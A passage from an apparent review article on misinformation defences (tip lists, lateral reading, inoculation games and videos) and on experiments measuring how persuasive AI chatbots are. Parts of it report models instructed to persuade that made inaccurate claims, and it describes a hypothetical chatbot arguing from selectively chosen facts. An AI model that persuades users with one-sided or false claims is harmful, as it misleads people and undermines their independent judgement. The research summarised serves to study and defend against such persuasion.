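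Interviewers conducted the face-to-face survey in a largely rural part of northern India and read the headlines aloud. Only 11% of these participants used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the Indian online sample, so most had little experience of judging online news, and the tips may have depended on habits they didn't have.

The tips also made people more doubtful of mainstream news. In the United States, belief fell most for headlines people already found less plausible, which suggests that readers applied the tips selectively. The Indian online sample showed no such pattern, and Guess and colleagues suspect that these participants became more sceptical of headlines in general.

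Because people read far more true stories than false ones, Guess and colleagues used records of Americans' browsing to estimate the tips' overall effect. They calculated that people would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they encountered if they had seen the tips and 62.9% if they had not. This gain of 1.7 percentage points is much smaller than the 26.5% improvement suggests.

The balance can be worse on other subjects. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, a study of US adults, found that the intervention made people more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* offers a possible explanation for such results. People normally assume that what others tell them is true, and training may weaken this assumption without helping them decide when to drop it. Van der Linden and colleagues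 point out that some extra doubt may be healthy when a reputable outlet sensationalises a true story. They also report that giving people feedback on their answers can counteract unwanted scepticism.

### Lateral reading and online search

Tip lists mostly cover what to look for in the story itself. Professional fact-checkers tend to leave the page and check what other sources say about it, a technique called lateral reading. For instance, someone using it on an unfamiliar health site would open a new tab and look up who runs the site before reading its articles.

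Students can quickly learn to leave a website and consult other sources when judging it. In an online college course, 87 students completed four one-hour modules with videos and exercises on judging websites about nutrition. Only 3 left a site to consult another source before the modules, but 67 did afterwards. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* tested lessons across an urban school district, assigning students in groups rather than individually. Those who had the lessons improved significantly at judging the credibility of online content.

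A recent trial with adults found less benefit. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested two kinds of training on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One taught people to investigate the news outlet by lateral reading, and the other to search for evidence about the claim itself. Both led to small improvements in discernment, but some could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in all groups, so practice or some other influence may have contributed to the later scores.

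Searching online can also make false news seem more believable. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged popular news articles with or without searching online. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true and which were false or misleading. The table shows by how many percentage points searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true.

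| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. Same articles 3 to 6 months later, same people before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

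Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment, but this does not always mean that people became worse at telling true from false. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose by at least as much, so searching seems to have made people more willing to believe articles in general. In experiments 2 to 4, people judged each article before and after searching, and belief rose more for false articles than for true ones, which suggests that they became worse at telling the two apart. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed their answer to false or misleading.

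The likely reason is that search engines sometimes return little reliable information about a false story, which researchers call a data void. Low-quality sites often repeat one another's stories, so someone looking for independent confirmation may find several copies of the same falsehood. In experiment 5, Aslett and colleagues recorded Google results with a browser plug-in. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched, while those who saw only very reliable sites were not. The researchers did not assign people to good or bad results, so this does not prove that the results caused the difference.

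Search results also depended on what people typed. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. People with better digital literacy were less likely to paste in the headline or address.

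Searching helped in another study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people who had watched misleading videos rated the content less credible after an internet search (1.9, down from 2.2). A search can therefore correct a falsehood or reinforce it, depending on the query and what others have published. Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search but did not train them in lateral reading, so their results are a warning about searching in general but don't show that trained readers would make the same mistakes.

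### Longer courses

Longer training gives people more time to practise, but it does not always work. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 health-related media literacy programmes in which those lasting at least five hours were more likely to work than those lasting under an hour. They also describe an eight-week online health literacy course that had no detectable effect immediately or six months later.

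Two experiments in India show how much results can differ. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person training during the 2019 elections, in an experiment with 1,224 people. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the training did not improve participants' ability to identify misinformation. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency in Bihar to test a four-month classroom curriculum in a field experiment with 13,500 students in 583 villages.

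Students offered the course became better at telling true health information from false. They also relied more on scientific sources and less on unreliable news sources. These effects were still present four months later, while the tip-list and German trials had much shorter follow-ups. The students' parents also became more discerning, apparently because the students passed on what they had learned.

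Students in the Bihar trial who had learned to judge health information also became better at judging political misinformation, which is evidence that the skill transfers between subjects. Both tasks involved deciding whether information was true. The trial did not test whether students could resist someone who argued back.

It is unclear why this course succeeded where shorter training had failed. The students were younger than the participants in the earlier Indian experiments, and they learned at school over months, so length alone may not explain the difference. Internet experience does not seem to have been essential. One of the researchers writes in The Wire's *Can media literacy help battle misinformation* that only 19% of the sample reported using the internet.

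### What the techniques need in order to work

Lateral reading and searching for a claim both take time, so they work best when the claim stays the same while the reader checks it. Thousands of people may see the same headline, so fact-checkers have a reason to investigate it, and later readers can find their verdict. A chatbot can write a new version of a claim for one user and change it when the user objects. The user can still look up the underlying fact, but may find nothing about the particular argument.

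Lateral reading also requires a source to investigate, such as a website or news outlet. A user who knows which company runs a chatbot still doesn't know where a particular statement came from. If the chatbot names a source, the user can look it up, but has to check whether it is reliable and whether the chatbot has represented it correctly.

Tip lists need less time, but they depend on warning signs such as a shocking headline or an unfamiliar web address. A calm, well-written chatbot reply may contain none of these. Prebunking games and videos also depend on people noticing warning signs.

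People also need a reason to check. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news when asked to judge it. It concludes that most people can already spot the kind of false news used in these studies, but may lack the motivation to do so or may do so selectively. The American trial of Facebook's tips fits this explanation. People who read the tips rated headlines more accurately, but Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in visits to false news, mainstream news or fact-checking sites among those who shared their browsing data.

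## Inoculation: learning manipulation techniques in advance

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by studying truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear them disputed, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after meals. He reasoned that people would defend a truism badly because they had never had to, and that a mild attack would prepare them for a stronger one, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

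*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes two parts of his method. The first was a warning that someone might attack the belief, which psychologists call threat, to give people a reason to resist. The second was a weakened counterargument with its refutation, to give them practice in resisting. For instance, a participant might read that brushing wears away tooth enamel, then read why normal brushing does not. Later they would read a full-strength attack and rate how certain they still were. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, recount the main result, which was that the attack had less effect on inoculated people than on those who had read only supporting arguments or had no preparation.

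This method protects whatever the person already believes. That is useful if the belief is correct, but *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that people often start with inaccurate beliefs on controversial topics. Inoculating someone's opinion on a disputed policy could make them harder to persuade with good arguments as well as bad ones. McGuire also thought the method worked only for beliefs that nobody had challenged before, but according to the Pulitzer Center, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden argued that inoculation could also help people who had already encountered the misinformation.

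### From arguments to techniques

Refuting one false claim may do little to protect people against the next. Van der Linden and his colleague Jon Roozenbeek therefore set out to teach the techniques that many false claims share. Someone who learns how a fake expert lends authority to a claim about vaccines might recognise another fake expert in a story about the climate.

They also turned the reading exercise into a browser game, Bad News, in which the player spreads misinformation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) lists the six techniques that players use: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. A five-minute version about COVID-19, Go Viral!,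 covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

The game Bad Vaxx applies the same approach to vaccines. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three randomised trials with 2,326 people in total. Players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content, more confident that they could, and more careful about what they would share. On some measures, people who played a character fighting misinformation did better than those who played one spreading it.

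### Do the games teach discernment?

Early studies of Bad News mostly measured whether players trusted false headlines less after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five papers on Bad News and Go Viral! to find out whether players had become more discerning or only more suspicious. They measured discernment by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing. Their index of response bias runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means players leaned toward answering "false". The table shows some of their results.

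| Experiment | People | Discernment, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, players | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group for these players | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, players | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group for these players | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

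Players became more inclined to answer "false" in all three experiments. Their discernment rose slightly, but so did that of the comparison groups, which had not played the games. The large survey had no comparison group, and its true and false headlines were poorly matched. Seabrooke and colleagues note that the true headlines had received so much news coverage that players already rated them near the top of the scale, while the survey's researchers had invented the false ones. More suspicion could therefore lower ratings of the false headlines and barely change ratings of the true ones.

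New experiments by other researchers found the same pattern. For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, four teams of students at the University of Victoria tested 353 undergraduates. After participants played Bad News, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, their belief in true tweets fell by 0.51, and their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

An experiment with 1,002 people in India seemed to be an exception, because players became clearly more discerning (d = 0.45). However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian adults aged 18 to 40, varying which set came first, and found no significant change in discernment or bias. Participants who saw the headlines in the original order shifted toward answering "false" but showed no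 significant gain in discernment. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30, but could have missed a much smaller one.

Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. The Communication Initiative reports that truth discernment increased significantly in a study where Bad News players rated misinformation that had circulated online. Seabrooke and colleagues list the same experiment, with 1,216 players, as showing almost no change in discernment (d = 0.02) and a shift of 0.37 in bias.

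Proponents of inoculation, including van der Linden, replied with a larger analysis that also separated discernment from bias. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall.

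In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford says this evidence moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, more experiments of the same kind would not remove it. Stafford also points to an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found that participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

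The two sides analysed different sets of studies, so each could be right about its own. Inoculation may help people recognise items that clearly display a technique they have learned, while Bad News does little for their judgement of ordinary true and false headlines. Adding feedback can probably improve the games. In an experiment with 2,558 people that Seabrooke and colleagues list, playing Bad News alone shifted people toward answering "false" by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 when they also completed exercises with feedback. Even with feedback, discernment improved by only 0.06.

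### Videos on social media

Videos reach people who wouldn't choose to play a game about misinformation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues developed five short videos about manipulation techniques and tested some of them as YouTube advertisements (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). When asked a quiz question within 24 hours, viewers recognised the technique they had seen about 5% to 10% more often than people who had not seen the video, according to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*.

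That paper reports a much larger effect on Instagram, where a 19-second advertisement warned British users aged 18 to 34 about emotional manipulation. In a later poll, 60% of the viewers who answered recognised this technique in an invented headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The poll had only one headline and two possible answers, and because the headline was manipulative, anyone who had become more suspicious of headlines in general would also have done better. The treatment group also included only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement, about 12% of those it reached, so the groups were not random.

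The largest test with older adults followed a Google campaign before the 2024 European elections. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) surveyed 19,735 people aged 45 and over (average age 57). They randomly assigned each person to a video about one manipulation technique or a film of Lionel Messi's football highlights. The techniques were scapegoating, decontextualisation (leaving out essential context) and discrediting opponents with personal attacks. Participants then saw manipulative items and harmless items on the same topics. They rated how manipulative each item was and chose a technique from a list or "None of the above".

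The table shows the effects of the 50-second videos in standard deviations.

| | Scapegoating | Decontextualisation | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the technique in manipulative items | +0.36 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Answering "None of the above" for harmless items | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Gap between ratings of manipulative and harmless items | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 |

Viewers found the technique more often where it was present, but they also found techniques more often where there were none. Biddlestone and colleagues nevertheless report that "technique discernment" improved by 0.20 to 0.38, the largest effects in the study. They calculated this score by subtracting the percentage of correct answers on harmless items from the percentage of correct answers on manipulative ones. Someone who gets every item right therefore scores 0, while someone who names the technique every time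 scores 100. Because the score rises when people become more suspicious of all items, the improvement is not evidence of better discernment.

The published effects look more modest when roughly converted into percentages. The scapegoating video raised correct answers by about 14 percentage points on manipulative items and lowered them by about 8 on harmless ones. If half the items were manipulative, overall accuracy would rise by about 3 points. If only one in ten were manipulative, viewers would mislabel about five more harmless items for every extra manipulative one they caught.

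The ratings are better evidence, and they are more favourable. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the list of answers, which included unfamiliar techniques as decoys, may have confused people. Viewers rated manipulative items as more manipulative without significantly changing their ratings of harmless ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. But the gains were very small, and when the researchers analysed each country separately, they found gains in only five of the 12.

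Most of the videos worked about equally well across the ages in the sample, so the study gives little reason to think that inoculation fails older people. Because it included nobody under 45, it cannot show whether younger adults would have gained more. The video on discrediting made older participants, but not the youngest ones, more confident that they could detect manipulation. This could be a drawback if their confidence grew more than their skill.

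### Decay and boosters

The protection from inoculation fades, apparently because people forget the lesson. Maertens and colleagues studied this in five experiments published in 2025. According to Neuroscience News, more than 11,000 people took part and received the inoculation as a text, a video or a game.

The researchers also tested boosters, short follow-ups meant to prolong the protection. In the final video experiment, described in Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a booster that helped people remember the lesson preserved the whole effect for 30 days. A booster that renewed the sense of threat preserved about 86%, as did showing the original video again. The boosters did not reliably make people feel more motivated, even when they improved memory. These results suggest that remembering the lesson matters more for lasting protection than the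 sense of threat, which McGuire thought was needed to motivate people. All the participants were American, and in one experiment up to 60% had dropped out by day 30, so comparisons between boosters are uncertain.

The Instagram study found a gap of 22 percentage points five months after the advertisement. The researchers did not know whether the same people had answered both polls, and users who remembered the advertisement may have been more likely to respond. The result is therefore weaker evidence of lasting protection than an experiment that followed the same participants would provide.

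### Protection beyond the lesson

To help against a chatbot, inoculation would have to work on arguments that the lesson did not cover. Banas and Rains (2010) found some support for this in a meta-analysis of 50 years of research. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports their finding that refuting different arguments from those in the later attack protected people as well as refuting the same ones. Someone who has learned to answer the claim about tooth enamel might also resist a claim that brushing damages the gums. But both claims attack the same belief, so the person already knows which side to defend, whereas someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy does not.

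The European trials tested whether learning about one manipulation technique protects people against others. The long video on decontextualisation also helped people tell manipulative items that used scapegoating or discrediting from harmless ones. But it made harmless items about the scapegoating topics seem more manipulative, so part of this wider effect was suspicion.

Recognising a technique is also different from recognising a falsehood. In five studies with 7,286 people, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) taught participants to identify emotional manipulation. Participants learned to do this, but they became better at telling true from false only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy. Emotion is a poor guide to whether a story is true, since an accurate report of a disease outbreak can also be frightening. The result also fits evidence that people can often judge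 news but don't think to do so.

Inoculation against climate disinformation had a similarly narrow effect. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action. It did not improve their judgement of true statements, or of false statements that supported action.

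### Inoculation by chatbot

Unlike a video, a chatbot can adapt an inoculation to what the learner already thinks. Szabó and colleagues built a chatbot that first disputed a true belief and then guided the user to refute the misconceptions it had raised. Each participant worked through four topics: exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They talked with the chatbot about one topic, read a supportive essay on another, wrote their own refutations on another, and had no preparation for the remaining one. They then read a persuasive essay containing misinformation and rated their certainty in the true belief on McGuire's original 15-point scale.

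Among the 61 participants analysed, certainty fell by an average of 2.18 points with no preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and no preparation was statistically significant, but an overall test of the four conditions was not (p = 0.09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, certainty fell only 0.32 points less with the chatbot than with no preparation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

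The chatbot's advantage may depend on which participants the researchers left out. They removed outliers before the comparisons, and the resulting averages do not add up. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.50 after the essay, which should give a total fall of 0.26, but the reported total is 1.35. The same calculation for reading gives a fall of 1.51, but the reported total is 0.54. The reported totals would therefore make reading better than the chatbot. Each calculation probably excluded different people. With so few participants, the experiment shows that the method is feasible but gives little evidence that it works better than reading.

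*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,432 registered voters, around the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o refuted rumours either about non-citizens voting or about errors in the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants had a scripted conversation with a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same information. A control group received material on neutral topics, such as planning how to vote. Everyone then read published articles that promoted the rumours.

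The prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the control group. When the researchers contacted participants again after the election, the difference was 0.20. Articles reduced belief about as much as chatbots did, although only 624 people were assigned to articles, too few to rule out a small difference. This suggests that most of the effect came from the information rather than the conversation.

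Participants also believed the rumours on the other topic less, by 0.48 points, even though nobody had refuted those for them. This effect may have been larger because they had not just read articles promoting those rumours. Both topics concerned election fraud, so the protection only had to carry over to a similar topic. All the rumours were false, so the experiment could not show whether people would still accept a true report of an election problem. The lesson does not seem to have made people more cynical about elections, since confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but this gain was no longer detectable after the vote.

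In both experiments, the AI taught participants and the misinformation came from a fixed text, so participants never had to resist an AI that was trying to persuade them. The essay in the study by Szabó and colleagues repeated four misconceptions that the chatbot had helped people refute. Unlike that essay, a persuasive chatbot could respond to a remembered refutation by conceding the point and trying another argument.

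### Persuasion without a visible technique

Lessons about manipulation techniques help only if a message uses a technique that the person can recognise. Several of the techniques in Bad News, such as trolling and impersonating people through fake accounts, are social media tactics that would be of little use to a chatbot in a private conversation. In the Google DeepMind experiment on policy, the model instructed not to deceive anyone still changed people's beliefs, though few of its replies showed any sign of manipulation.

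Such a model can argue from selected facts. For example, a chatbot instructed to win support for a rent cap could give accurate figures for how much tenants would save and leave out equally accurate evidence that builders might put up fewer homes. Its replies would contain nothing false, frightening or abusive.

Of the techniques in the European trials, decontextualisation is the closest to this, and it was also the hardest to recognise. Participants correctly named it in 36% of the items that used it, compared with 53% for scapegoating and 58% for discrediting. The videos about it improved recognition but left viewers less confident that they could detect it. Yet an item could contain a clue, such as a photograph of a peaceful protest under a headline about violence. In a conversation about rents, the missing evidence would be outside the conversation, so the user would have to know about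 it or look for it.

McGuire's original method could supply that evidence in advance, because it teaches people the arguments on a particular topic. But a teacher would have to know which topic the chatbot would raise and which side it would take.

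## How conversation with AI changes minds

A defence can work in a conversation only if it addresses whatever is changing the person's mind. Researchers have measured how much chatbots change people's views and tested several explanations. They did not train anyone in media skills first, so any conclusions about those skills from their experiments are inferences.

### The standard experiment

Like the Google DeepMind study on policy, most of these experiments ask participants to rate their attitudes before and after the chat. Researchers usually add a control group that has no persuasive conversation, because thinking about the question may be enough to change people's answers. The persuasive effect is the attitude change that the conversation causes. If people who talked with the chatbot average 61 out of 100 afterward and the control group averages 52, the persuasive effect is 9 points.

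In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant to adopt a particular position. Participants were required to complete only two rounds of messages but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the position beforehand.

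Campaign advertisements help show how large these effects are. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models released in 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real advertisements. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven of them in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's about 5.9, but the advertisement figure came from an earlier study and needed a statistical adjustment.

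Part of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from its text and doesn't depend on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had people read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive, so the message alone achieved roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They used GPT-4 to challenge Americans' views on immigration and on the role of teachers' politics in the classroom. Single messages and six-turn conversations moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. This result may be compatible with a 40% to 50% advantage for conversation, because on effects this small that advantage would be only 1 or 2 points, and the experiments could reliably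 detect only differences of 2 points or more.

### Many facts at once

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others described techniques such as storytelling. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simplest instruction.

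The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else that comes with more claims, such as longer replies, could also contribute.

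Training also made a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A later version of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained it was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version. By comparison, the researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power to build a model adds 1.6 points.

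More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. But when the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points. Such conversations contained about 22 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

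The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, and 16% of claims were inaccurate, which is about one per conversation. A reader who spotted that one would still see four or five accurate claims chosen to support the same side.

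This pattern is hard to counter with the defences that people learn for news. Checking 22 claims by lateral reading would take much longer than the chat. Tip lists and prebunking lessons, which depend on warning signs, would help little.

However, more facts do not make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the information instruction from Hackenburg's experiments and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 did slightly better with it, but the differences could be due to chance. This may be partly because capable models already use plenty of information without being told to. In this experiment, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, while the typical participant wrote 68.

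### Voters

Election experiments have also tested whether facts make chatbots more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people discuss the candidates with a chatbot that favoured one of them, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, they told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. When the Canadian chatbots could use facts, people who talked with the one supporting Pierre Poilievre were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked with the one supporting his rival, Mark Carney. When the chatbots were told to avoid facts, the gap was about 3 points. The instruction made no significant difference to whether people said they would vote for Carney, or for either main candidate in Poland.

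The researchers also looked for 27 persuasive strategies in the conversations. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

The effects were smaller in the United States, where most people already had a firm preference. The chatbots moved support toward their candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and they influenced that candidate's opponents more than supporters. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen and colleagues caution against such comparisons because the advertisement figures come from different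 studies with different participants.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This basic awareness was not enough to stop their views from shifting. The experiment cannot show whether it reduced the effect, because every participant had it.

Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later. This estimate depends on how closely each person's immediate change predicted their later change. Lin and colleagues also used a more direct method, comparing the randomly assigned groups again at the follow-up. They found that about 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, which could be due to chance. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but intentions to vote for Trump showed no lasting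 difference.

Studies of policy opinions give stronger evidence that some of the change lasts. In Hackenburg's first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks, about the same share as for a video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy.

### Tailored arguments

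A chatbot that knows someone's age, job and politics could choose arguments to suit them. Researchers disagree about how much this adds.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people without them. That increase would raise a 50% chance to 64%.

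That comparison combines the effect of facing an AI opponent with the effect of giving it personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without that information isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review of persuasion by language models, had already concluded from an early version of the study that personalisation was crucial. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and corrected the p-value to 0.07. Tailoring raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase.

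Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation much more precisely. They tried three methods, from describing the person's views in the model's instructions to training models on personal data. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from personalisation.

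The corrected debate result is too imprecise to contradict these findings. The three studies suggest that giving a chatbot a profile of the user makes it slightly more persuasive. Adapting to the user may still matter, because even a chatbot without a profile can respond to what the person writes. None of the studies tested a chatbot that knew someone from months of private conversations.

A user who has learned about targeted advertising might try to resist persuasion by asking why they are seeing a particular argument. If Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is right, removing all tailoring would reduce the average effect, which is more than 9 points, by only about half a point.

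### Arguing back less

McGuire's inoculation exercises gave people practice in counterarguing. Counterarguing should suit a conversation better than checking web pages does, because the user can object at any time. However, people may be less inclined to object to a machine than to a person.

In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the person started with. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

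Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so they may see little point in arguing with it. If so, someone could know how to answer a bad argument from an AI but not try.

Other experiments have not found that an AI persuades people better when they know it is an AI. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot discussed immigration either as an AI or while posing as a human participant. The two versions differed in persuasive effect by 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.065. The chatbot's overall effect was 0.36, so the label could not have changed it by more than about a fifth. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories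 even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. A chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

The topic could explain the difference. Few people have strong views about when to exercise, so they may need a reason to argue, such as a human opponent. Many people already have objections ready on immigration and may raise them with a human or an AI. No experiment has compared the two kinds of topic directly. Some people may also have realized that their supposedly human opponent was an AI. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants correctly identified GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time.

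Even people who argue back may run out of objections, because the chatbot can answer each one. A person who has practised refuting one argument might need several more refutations within a few minutes.

### True and false conclusions

The same methods can correct a mistaken belief or create one. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people had three-round conversations with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites the study as evidence that language models can have large and lasting effects on beliefs that matter to people.

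Later experiments tested the approach on conspiracy theories about two recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the conversations lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. They lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of information did, so the list alone lowered belief by only about 1 point. Participants had described the theory in their own words, so the chatbot could respond to each person's version.

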